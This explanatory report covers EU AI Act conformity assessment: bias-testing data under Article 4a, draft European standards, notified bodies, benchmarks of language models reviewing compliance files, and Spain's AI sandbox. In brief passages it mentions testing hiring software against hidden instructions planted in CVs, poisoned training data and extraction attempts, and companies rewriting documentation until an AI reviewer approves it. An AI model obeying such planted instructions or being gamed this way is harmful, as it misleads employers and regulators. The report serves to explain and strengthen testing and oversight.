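| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Explain why tests with invented applicants are not enough |
| (b) Limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and block use of the data for training other products |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Let only named testers with a duty of confidentiality open the file |
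| (d) No transmission or transfer to other parties, and no other access by them | Keep the file inside the company |
| (e) Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting the data |
| (f) A record of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write down the reasons before the test |

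The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, called for a return to the stricter standard. The final text restored it. The two bodies also stressed that data protection authorities would be the first to supervise the use of this exception, so a provider may have to justify the same test to two authorities.

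The amendment also extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. An employer may now check its own applicants' results for bias, but the European Parliament and Council specified that the amendment does not require this.

#### Can an outside auditor see the data?

Read literally, condition (d) rules this out, because a consultancy that the provider hired to test for ethnic bias would be another party, and so would a university researcher. The condition guards against leaks, since a leaked list of job applicants by religion or ethnicity could do serious harm. But it may also prevent the people best placed to check the provider's figures independently from recalculating them.

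"Other parties" in Article 4a can also be read more narrowly. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, the firms that handle data for another company on its instructions. If "other parties" has the same meaning, the provider could hire an auditor as its processor. But the wording is different, and an auditor who works on the provider's instructions is less independent.

Condition (d) also seems to conflict with a notified body's right of access to the test data of a biometric system. That more specific right probably prevails, because a notified body could not do its job without it, but Article 4a contains no exception for it.

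Condition (d) may also keep the data from the people who could fix the problem. After the sale, the employer can ask applicants about their ethnicity, while the provider controls the model. If the employer finds that the system underrates a minority, the condition appears to stop it from sending the provider the individual records that show where the scores go wrong.

Authorities have said little about this. The joint opinion does not discuss condition (d). In their questions for developers, Punzi and colleagues treat it partly as a security issue, asking whether logs record every access to the data so that the company can detect unauthorised viewing or transmission. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together, which will also cover bias detection. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association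 of privacy professionals, reported that the two bodies could adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Until then, an auditor's safest option may be to leave the data with the provider. The auditor could write the analysis code, have the provider's authorised staff run it, and receive only totals, such as 44 selected out of 200. The auditor would still have to trust that the provider used the complete file, and totals can identify people in very small groups. *Co-designing for Compliance* develops a more technical solution for hiring, based on multi-party computation, a form of cryptography in which several organisations calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data. This would serve the purpose of condition (d), though a strict authority might argue that even encrypted fragments count as "transmitted".

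Condition (e) also makes auditing harder. If the provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, an authority that arrives two years later can read the test report but cannot repeat the test on the same people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the assumption that providers need sensitive data only briefly, because AI agents need continuous bias checks. The same objection applies to hiring software that keeps learning after sale.

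#### Proxies and synthetic data

A tester without data on ethnicity can estimate it from names or postcodes, but errors in the estimates tend to hide discrimination. Suppose that, in the worked example, the estimate puts 10% of group A in group B and 20% of group B in group A, regardless of whether the system selected them. The ratio would rise from 0.73 to about 0.85, and the system would seem to pass the four-fifths rule. A tester can correct for this if a smaller sample with known ethnicity shows how often the estimate is wrong. But inferring someone's ethnicity may produce sensitive data, in which case the tester still needs to rely on Article 4a or another exception.

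Synthetic applicants avoid the privacy problem, and condition (a) requires the provider to consider them first. They work well for testing whether a name or a pronoun changes a score. They are less suitable for finding indirect discrimination, because they contain only the patterns that their creator put in. For example, if refugees often have gaps in their employment records but the synthetic refugees have none, the test will not reveal whether the system penalises refugees for those gaps. A provider could use this limitation to justify a comparison with real data under condition (a), if it can explain which pattern the synthetic applicants are likely to lack.

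## What do the European standards settle about testing?

For nearly every test described so far, the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the number of cases. European standards could narrow these choices, because the AI Act relies on them to turn phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy into instructions engineers can follow. By early December 2026 only one standard had legal effect, and it covers how a company organises its work. The drafts that deal with testing mostly prescribe procedures, and the central draft lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk.

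### How a standard gains legal effect

The process starts with a request from the Commission, which first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request and lists ten subjects: risk management, data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The new request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU.

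In 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Experts join it through their national standards body. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, but they do not vote or write the text. A finished draft goes to "enquiry", a stage when national bodies and other interested parties can comment. Normally the members then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

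A published standard has no effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission checks whether the standard meets the request and the law. A provider that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities. If a cited standard required providers of hiring software to test it on at least 1,000 qualified applicants, and the CV-screening company did so, an authority that found the test too small would have to show that it did not meet the Act's requirements. Without such a standard, the company would have to explain why 1,000 was enough.

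The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act and must state which relevant requirements the standard leaves out. A provider could therefore have the presumption for logging but not for accuracy.

### Delays and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that work on the standards was significantly late. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. A new request in June 2025 set a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away, which the two organisations missed.

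In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the standard was published.

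This shortcut could give legal effect to a standard with known faults. For example, a consumer organisation might point out that a draft on human oversight lets providers test the override button without watching a recruiter use it. If the enquiry was still positive overall, CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft unchanged and the Commission could cite it. Providers could then rely on the flawed version until a better one replaced it.

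CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, which remains open to everyone. The Commission can also refuse to cite an inadequate standard. Further delay would also leave companies to prepare for the high-risk duties without knowing which tests authorities will accept.

### Where the standards stand

The only standard with legal effect is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal.

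EN 18286 changes testing much less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests with its claim that "this standard changes everything." The standard supports Article 17 and specifies how a company should set up, run and maintain its procedures for matters such as governance and documentation. An auditor can use it to judge those procedures, but it does not settle whether the system behaves acceptably.

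The table shows the status of the other main standards. It draws on a July 2026 list from Luxembourg's standards authority (Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026), the drafts themselves, and the catalogue of iTeh, a company that sells standards. "End of 2026" in the last column is the target from October 2025.

| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|---|
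| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development in July 2026 | End of 2026 |
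| Accuracy and robustness in general | None among the major drafts listed | – | – |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Data sets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 | End of 2026 |

The two catalogue dates are already later than the target. The date for logging also falls after 28 February 2027, when the Commission's request expires, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request.

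The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, it would cite the cybersecurity standard in April 2027 and the logging standard around the start of September, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The catalogue allows eight months between enquiry and publication for one of these drafts and twelve for the other. A draft that entered enquiry in January 2027 and moved at a similar speed would gain legal effect between December 2027 and April 2028, which is probably too late for the first providers.

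The most important gap for testing is in standards for accuracy and robustness. The Commission asked for standards on both, but the only accuracy draft in the Luxembourg list of major European projects is for computer vision. That draft would help a company whose software reads emotions from video, but not one whose software scores written CVs. The international bodies ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 23282, a standard for evaluating language-processing systems, which might suit hiring software better.

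The Commission accepts an international standard only if it fits the purpose of the Act. It has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in organisations, as a way to meet Article 17, because the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must therefore do more to meet Article 17.

### What the drafts demand of tests

The risk management draft matters most for testing, because Article 9 contains the main duty to test. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks they accept, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its chapter on testing covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and how the provider monitors and reports its tests.

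The draft defines a test plan as a detailed description of what the tests should achieve, how, and when, and places it in the provider's risk management file. A dated plan would help an auditor check that the provider set its threshold before the test.

Some of the definitions give providers considerable freedom. A test report "may contain statistical analysis", so a report that gives a 4% miss rate without any measure of uncertainty would fit the definition. "Verification" means confirming with objective evidence that a requirement is met, and that evidence can come from document reviews as well as tests. A company might therefore verify its warning about unreadable CVs by reading the design documents, without testing the system on a bad scan.

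Because the draft leaves the acceptable level of risk open, identical systems can pass at one company and fail at another. If two companies sell systems that miss 30% of qualified applicants, the one that accepts a miss rate of up to 10% must fail its system, while the one that accepts up to 40% can pass it, even though both may have followed the same procedure. The draft sets some limits by requiring objective criteria and requiring the provider to take account of the state of the art. If competing products miss only 10%, the second company will struggle to justify accepting 40%. But under internal control, nobody outside the company checks its choice before the system is sold.

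An annex to the draft discusses how to set such criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The annex is "informative" (guidance only), so a provider can follow the standard without applying it.

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is more specific about the kinds of test. It has separate clauses on tests with poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attempts to extract confidential information, and on red teaming. It also covers what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption could decide the result when hiring software is tested with hidden instructions in CVs, because an applicant who knows which language model the software uses can write a more effective instruction than one who is guessing.

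The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, but its clause on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, which leaves little room for pass marks for different kinds of system. If a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify this in the technical documentation.

The logging draft determines what evidence will exist after a system goes on sale. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the provider decides how traceable the system's operation must be, based on the harm that could occur. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs must last long enough for someone to identify it and trace its cause. For example, rejecting a job applicant may count as irreversible harm once someone else has the job, and the applicant may not complain until months later. The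 logs should also let an authority verify that the system in use matched the version sold. An auditor needs to know this before applying old test results to a new complaint.

#### Should standards set numbers?

The Commission's request calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", but not for pass marks for every kind of system. The Commission wants providers to select, declare and reliably measure their own accuracy metrics and levels. A standard should set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified", and those metrics should be measured against suitably defined levels.

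This restraint is reasonable, since no single figure would suit every high-risk use. A committee of technical experts also probably should not decide how many qualified applicants a company may wrongly reject.

But the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, which it described to the European Ombudsman, requires tests that others can reproduce and a text clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A second laboratory could reproduce the 30% miss rate in the example above, but it would need to know which company's limit to apply to reach the same verdict. A standard that leaves this limit open may therefore meet the requirement for reproducible tests better than the requirement to rule out arbitrary choices.

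Standards could remove much of the arbitrariness without setting a pass mark. A standard for hiring software could prescribe how recruiters label the test CVs, set a minimum number of qualified applicants in the test, and require every provider to report its miss rate with an upper confidence bound. Providers would still choose their own limits on the miss rate, but employers and authorities could compare the results and spot an unusually lax limit.

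### What happens if the standards are late?

The CV-screening company uses internal control as its assessment procedure whether or not standards are available. Without them, it has to work out for itself what Articles 9 to 15 require and defend its answer if an authority asks.

Providers of biometric systems, by contrast, need a notified body until standards or common specifications cover all the technical requirements. For example, if the Commission had cited standards on everything except human oversight by December 2027, the company that reads emotions from video would still need a notified body.

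The delay could therefore lead to more outside testing of biometric systems at first, but the standards could reduce it once they arrive. The public would then have to rely on the provider's internal judgement instead of an outside one. That judgement would be better documented, but the risk management draft lets providers set their own thresholds.

A toy manufacturer that wants to apply standards instead of using a notified body also needs the complete set. Its duties start on 2 August 2028, so JTC 21 and the Commission have eight more months to finish the work. Some manufacturers, such as those of many medical devices, need a notified body whether or not the standards are ready, because their product law always requires one.

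### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do not sufficiently protect fundamental rights. It can do so only if it has not cited a standard that covers the requirements and does not expect to within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline, but enquiries have already begun on several drafts, so the Commission might find it hard to argue that it does not expect to cite a standard within a reasonable period.

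Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards. A provider that doesn't follow a standard can show that it meets the Act in another way, but one that doesn't follow common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent to them. If the specifications required a test on 1,000 qualified applicants, a company that tested its system on 200 would have to explain how its method gave equally good evidence.

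In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans for common specifications, because it valued the technical knowledge and the agreement among industry and society that standards reflect. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance could help the CV-screening company design its tests, but it would not give a presumption of conformity, so a biometric provider could not use it to avoid a notified body.

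### Should private committees make these decisions?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards are written. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, so the complaint was against the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see who is writing rules that affect fundamental rights. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and give the public access to minutes and working documents.

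Outsiders can see little of the drafting. ETUC, the trade union confederation that leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, notes in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes need consent to reveal who else took part.

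The complaint relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. In its February reply, the European Commission argued that these judgments apply only once a standard has been cited, because a draft has no legal effect. It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that it does not hold the experts' affiliations. It also said that it reviews each standard before citing it, although it cannot dictate the technical content.

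As evidence that interests were balanced, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. A small-business organisation also leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This counts against the claim that large companies control everything. But the questionnaire's results are behind a login, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients, which is what the complainant wanted to find out. A headcount is also weak evidence of influence. The Commission acknowledged that organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms struggle with the length and cost of the process.

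The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards and is working to involve civil society more, but she suggested ways for the Commission to press those bodies to be more open. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

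The decision clears the Commission of acting improperly, but it leaves open whether private committees should make these choices. The criticism is slightly misplaced on the level of acceptable risk, because the risk management draft leaves the provider to set that level. A company that decides in private how many qualified applicants its software may miss is even less open to the public than JTC 21.

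The criticism is stronger where the committee does decide something. The drafts count an interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person affected is unaware of it. This helps rejected applicants, who rarely learn why software gave them a low score, because a provider cannot conclude from a lack of complaints that nobody was harmed. A narrower definition would have let providers leave many of these cases out of their risk assessments, and few people outside the committee would have known who proposed it.

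## Who is qualified to carry out the audit?

The draft standards leave many decisions open, so the result of an assessment depends heavily on who makes those decisions. A notified body has to convince a public authority that it is independent and competent before it can assess any system. The Act does not require this of the employees who carry out internal control, the procedure used to assess most high-risk systems, including the CV-screening system.

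### What Article 31 requires of notified bodies

Suppose a company sells face-recognition software that football stadiums use to find banned fans in camera footage. This is remote biometric identification, one of the uses in Annex III, so without a full set of standards the company needs a notified body.

Article 31 requires the notified body to be independent of the software company, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, such as the stadium. The body's managers and assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also must not do other work that could compromise their judgement, especially consultancy, so they cannot advise the company on how to pass the audit and then certify its system. These rules make recruitment harder, because many people who know how to test face recognition work for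 firms that build it.

The notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data, and of the Act's requirements. It can subcontract tests to a laboratory if the provider agrees, but it remains responsible, and its own staff must know enough to judge the laboratory's work. For example, if the laboratory measured the error rate on passport photographs, the staff would have to realise that stadium cameras produce much worse images.

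The notified body must also keep the company's information confidential and have liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability.

Article 31 does not specify how many staff a notified body needs or how experienced they must be. National authorities decide this, and some may be stricter than others. A provider can choose a notified body in another member state, so one lenient authority could affect the whole EU market.

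### Accreditation and designation

A certification company becomes a notified body in several steps:

1. It usually starts by seeking accreditation from the national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that checks whether certifiers and laboratories are competent.
2. It applies to its country's notifying authority, stating which kinds of AI system it wants to assess. It attaches its accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other evidence that it meets Article 31.
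3. If the notifying authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have two weeks to object, or two months if there is no accreditation certificate.
5. If nobody objects, the company can start work as a notified body. The Commission gives it a number and adds it to a public list. The notifying authority continues to monitor it and can suspend or withdraw its designation.

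An organisation is always accredited for a particular kind of work, and each kind has its own international standard. The table shows what four kinds of accredited organisation could establish about the stadium software.

| Standard | Who it is for | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | The company follows its written procedure for approving new versions |
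| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems, who must also meet 17021-1 | The company's management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The software wrongly matches 3 in 10,000 visitors under stated conditions |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | The software meets the requirements, judging by the documents, tests and procedures |

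A behavioural audit mainly needs the skills of a testing laboratory, which can run repeatable tests and report the uncertainty of the results. A product certifier then decides whether the results are good enough, for example whether an error rate of 3 in 10,000 is acceptable when it means about 12 false matches at every game with 40,000 visitors. ISO/IEC 17065 requires any tests the certifier runs itself to meet the relevant parts of the laboratory standard.

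The association of European accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for assessments under Annex VII, though the recommendation is not binding. Jacobs and colleagues report that the association recommends this standard because the assessments cover technical documentation as well as quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) also identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI.

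A certifier accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has not shown that it can assess a technical system. The association nevertheless recommends that standard for some product-law procedures, provided that auditors also know the product. Jacobs and colleagues consider this adequate, but an auditor who knows radio equipment well may know little about machine learning, so the AI expertise required by Article 31 is still essential. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is also limited evidence of competence, because the Commission does not accept the related management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet Article 17.

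### Which systems a notified body can assess

The Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that define what each notified body is allowed to assess. There are three groups:

- Eleven AIP codes, one for each product law in Section A of Annex I. Medical devices, for example, are AIP 0111.
- Three AIB codes for biometric uses: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.
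- Eight AIH codes for the underlying technology. One covers expert systems and similar methods, and five cover machine learning, mostly by type of data. The last two cover generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and emerging technologies, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

According to the European Parliament and Council, the technology codes can be combined with a product or biometric code, so that a notified body is competent in both the technology and the product or biometric area. The table applies the codes to different versions of the stadium software. The annex contains no worked examples, so an authority might classify some versions differently.

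| Version of the software | Codes the notified body would probably need |
|---|---|
| Uses conventional machine learning to compare faces with photographs of banned fans | AIB 0201 (remote identification) and AIH 0204 (images and video) |
| Also estimates which fans are angry | The same two, plus AIB 0203 (emotion recognition) |
| Uses a general-purpose model to compare the faces | AIB 0201 and AIH 0301 (generative AI and general-purpose models) |
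| Acts as an agent that decides which cameras to search | AIB 0201 and AIH 0401 (emerging technologies), perhaps with AIH 0301 |

The last row is uncertain because AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most current agents run on general-purpose models, which already have a code. The category is also so broad that experience with one emerging technology may be of little use in assessing another. The Commission can add or change codes without new legislation.

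### Measures to increase the number of notified bodies

The Digital Omnibus made it easier for organisations that already certify products to become notified bodies under the AI Act. A certifier can submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for this. A certifier designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. Any applicant with an existing designation can reuse its documents and certificates.

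The amendment also temporarily allows existing notified bodies to assess high-risk AI in regulated products before being designated under the AI Act. They must apply for that designation by late January 2028, 18 months after the amendment's entry into force.

It is unclear how much this power will help. If it lasts 18 months, as a recital says, it would end about six months before the duties for regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, and would benefit only manufacturers that want an early assessment. But the article sets a deadline only for the application, so a notified body that applies in time could argue that it can keep using the power while it waits for a decision.

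A notified body also has this power only if the authority that notified it under product law checked its independence and competence, including its staff's knowledge of AI. An authority that approved a certifier of gas boilers years ago probably did not check whether its staff understood machine learning. Few notified bodies will qualify if authorities apply this condition strictly, but a looser approach may allow some to assess AI that they do not understand.

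The temporary power does not cover biometric systems outside regulated products, even though the duties for those systems begin first, so the stadium software company will need a fully designated notified body.

#### How many are ready?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of designated notified bodies or of member states with working authorities. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the work fell behind schedule. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, keeps an overview of the national authorities, but still described it as a work in progress in June 2026.

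A total would also be a poor measure of capacity. Ten notified bodies for medical devices would not help the stadium software company, so the useful figure is the number for each code. Similarly, an authority that exists in law may not yet have the staff or budget to inspect anything.

Some authorities will need the same expertise as notified bodies. If the police bought the stadium software, a market surveillance authority, often the data protection authority, would assess it instead of a notified body. Zenner (2024) lists making sure that this authority can act as a notified body as one of the member states' tasks. A data protection authority may know the law on biometric data well but have no one who has measured the error rate of a face-recognition system.

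### What if the audited company pays?

The stadium software company pays the notified body that decides whether it can sell its product. A notified body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. Article 31 prohibits consultancy and financial ties but does not remove this incentive to be lenient.

Supporters of the arrangement can cite decades of product certification by private assessors under public supervision. The accreditation body is a public authority that does not compete for customers, and it monitors the certifiers it has approved. A notified body that passes a bad product to keep one customer risks losing its designation, and therefore all its customers. Public testing would avoid the conflict of interest, but governments would have to hire scarce experts and companies might wait longer.

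However, public supervision has failed before. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality management, made eight visits over ten years, all announced in advance. It did not inspect the business records or have the implants tested. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

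The case shows that a notified body can miss a serious fault if it does not examine the product itself. It does not show that payment caused the failure, since a publicly funded assessor could also have relied on announced visits and paperwork. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits, but the AI Act's Annex VII does not mention them and lets the notified body accept the provider's own tests.

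The conflict of interest would be smaller if an authority chose the notified body and the company only paid the bill. This seems to be how it works for the few systems whose assessment the AI Office must arrange.

### Who is qualified to assess a system internally?

For the CV-screening system, an employee can run the tests, review them and prepare the declaration of conformity without any formal qualification. The provider's quality management system must set out who is responsible for what, but the Act does not specify what those people need to know.

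Article 4, the Act's general rule on staff knowledge, requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Digital Omnibus weakened it, the article required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. The amended article expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council argued that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones.

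That argument is reasonable for an office that uses a chatbot to draft emails, but less so for someone who assesses a high-risk system. The Act is stricter elsewhere. An employer must assign oversight of the CV-screening system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore requires competence of the recruiter who uses the system but not of the person who declared it fit for sale. Medical device law already requires most manufacturers to have a person responsible for compliance who has either a relevant degree and experience, or longer experience without a degree.

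A similar rule for AI would be difficult to write. Someone assessing the CV-screening system needs to understand sampling error, discrimination law and recruitment, and few people know all three well. Requiring a particular degree could exclude good assessors and would not make the remaining ones independent of their employer. A more practical rule might require the provider to record who assessed each requirement, what qualified them, and whether they had also built the system. An authority could then see, for example, whether anybody with statistical training had checked the sample size.

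### Can language models help?

Companies and authorities with too few experts may turn to language models to review technical documentation. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. (That would not pay for collecting and labelling thousands of test applications.)

#### AIReg-Bench

Marino and colleagues tested whether language models judge documentation the way legal experts do. They had a language model write 120 excerpts from the documentation of fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring. Each excerpt dealt with Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15. They told the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to build faults into the rest.

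Six people with legal training, some of them still students, reviewed the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models from 2024 and 2025 then did the same task, and the researchers compared their scores with the experts' median.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 113 of the 120 excerpts within one point of the experts' median. Its agreement with the median was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The weakest model, OpenAI's o3 mini, reached 0.62 and was usually too lenient, scoring 54% of excerpts above the median and only 2% below it. Prompting another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but also less accurate overall.

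The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.65 on a similar scale, and one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The "correct" answers are therefore uncertain. Gemini was not necessarily better than the experts, because the median of three scores evens out individual differences and is easier to match. Even a difference of one point could matter to a provider if it separates a doubtful case from a likely pass. The faults may also have been unusually easy for language models to spot, because a language model wrote them.

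#### The regenold challenge

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested AI systems on the Act itself. The consultancy regenold invited about 50 companies, university laboratories and individuals to enter AI assistants, and five took part. The assistants and three general-purpose systems answered 110 questions that the developers had not seen. A language model checked each answer against up to five criteria written by an expert. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 judgements sampled.

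In a harder version, the question came at the end of a longer conversation, and the user then suggested that the answer might contain errors. For five of the eight systems, the table gives the share of answers that met every criterion.

| System | Single question | Longer conversation with a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89% | 89% |
| Pharos Labs | 89% | 86% |
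| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89% | 85% |
| An anonymous entry from a university | 63% | 62% |

Pharos Labs came first and Ansvar AI second. They were the only entrants to beat all three general-purpose systems in both versions, but the overall score counted speed, brevity and the quality of references as well as correctness. On correct answers alone, they had little or no advantage over GPT-5.5. Nearly all the answers sounded professional, including the weakest system's, so a user could not judge an assistant by its tone.

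Some of the marking is debatable. One question asked whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. In 45 of 48 judgements, the answer failed a criterion that required a clear "no". Pharos Labs lost the mark for answering "not necessarily", which is arguably the better answer because such a system is high-risk if it profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion may reflect the question writer's preference.

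The questions also cover the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus. One is about an industrial robot, and its expected answer refers to Article 43(3), which no longer applies to machinery. An assistant that scored well could therefore give a company outdated advice.

#### What neither benchmark tests

In AIReg-Bench, language models read short excerpts, and in the regenold challenge they answered questions about the law. Neither test required them to review a complete technical file, interview staff, choose test cases or run the system they were assessing. High scores therefore suggest that language models can help look up rules and find gaps in documents, but do not show that they can carry out a behavioural audit.

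Suppose the CV-screening company's file reports a miss rate of 4%. A language model might notice that the file omits the number of applicants tested, but it could not tell from the file alone whether the company had made up the miss rate. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could adjust their documentation to get a favourable assessment. A company could ask a model to rewrite the file until another model approved it, without changing the software. To detect this, an assessor would need other evidence, such as the original test logs or a repeat of some of the tests.

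## How do trial assessments and sector audits work in practice?

No provider has yet had to put a system through the AI Act's conformity assessment, because the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. But Spain has run trial assessments with companies, notified bodies have certified medical software containing AI for years, and laboratories regularly measure the errors of face-recognition software. These cases show how assessments under the Act are likely to work, although each followed different rules.

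### Spain's sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, companies develop and test products with guidance from public authorities. Spain launched one for AI in April 2025. According to *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), an announcement by AESIA, the country's new AI supervisor, the authorities selected twelve high-risk systems from six sectors: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. AESIA reports 41 proposals, while the ministry responsible reports 44. Forty independent experts advised the participants.

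The companies first received training on their obligations, then adapted their systems, and finally checked them in what AESIA calls "conformity assessment simulations". These covered governance and documentation as well as behaviour, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias. SEDIA, the state secretariat that ran the sandbox, neither charged nor paid the companies. It let them withdraw and promised an evaluation report to those that finished. Eleven systems had finished when the sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

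SEDIA also told applicants that it would publish a report on the results, but in its closing announcement the ministry gave no error rates, did not identify any requirements that the companies found hard, and did not explain why one system was missing. The sandbox therefore shows that selected companies with free expert help could complete a simulated assessment in about 14 months. It is weak evidence of how long an ordinary provider would need, and it does not show how well the eleven systems worked.

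The main public product is a set of 16 guides, which the authorities drafted beforehand and improved with the participants. The guides are not binding and predate the Digital Omnibus. They use illustrative systems as examples, such as software that recommends employees for promotion, but still give some idea of where providers are likely to struggle.

### AESIA's assessment, step by step

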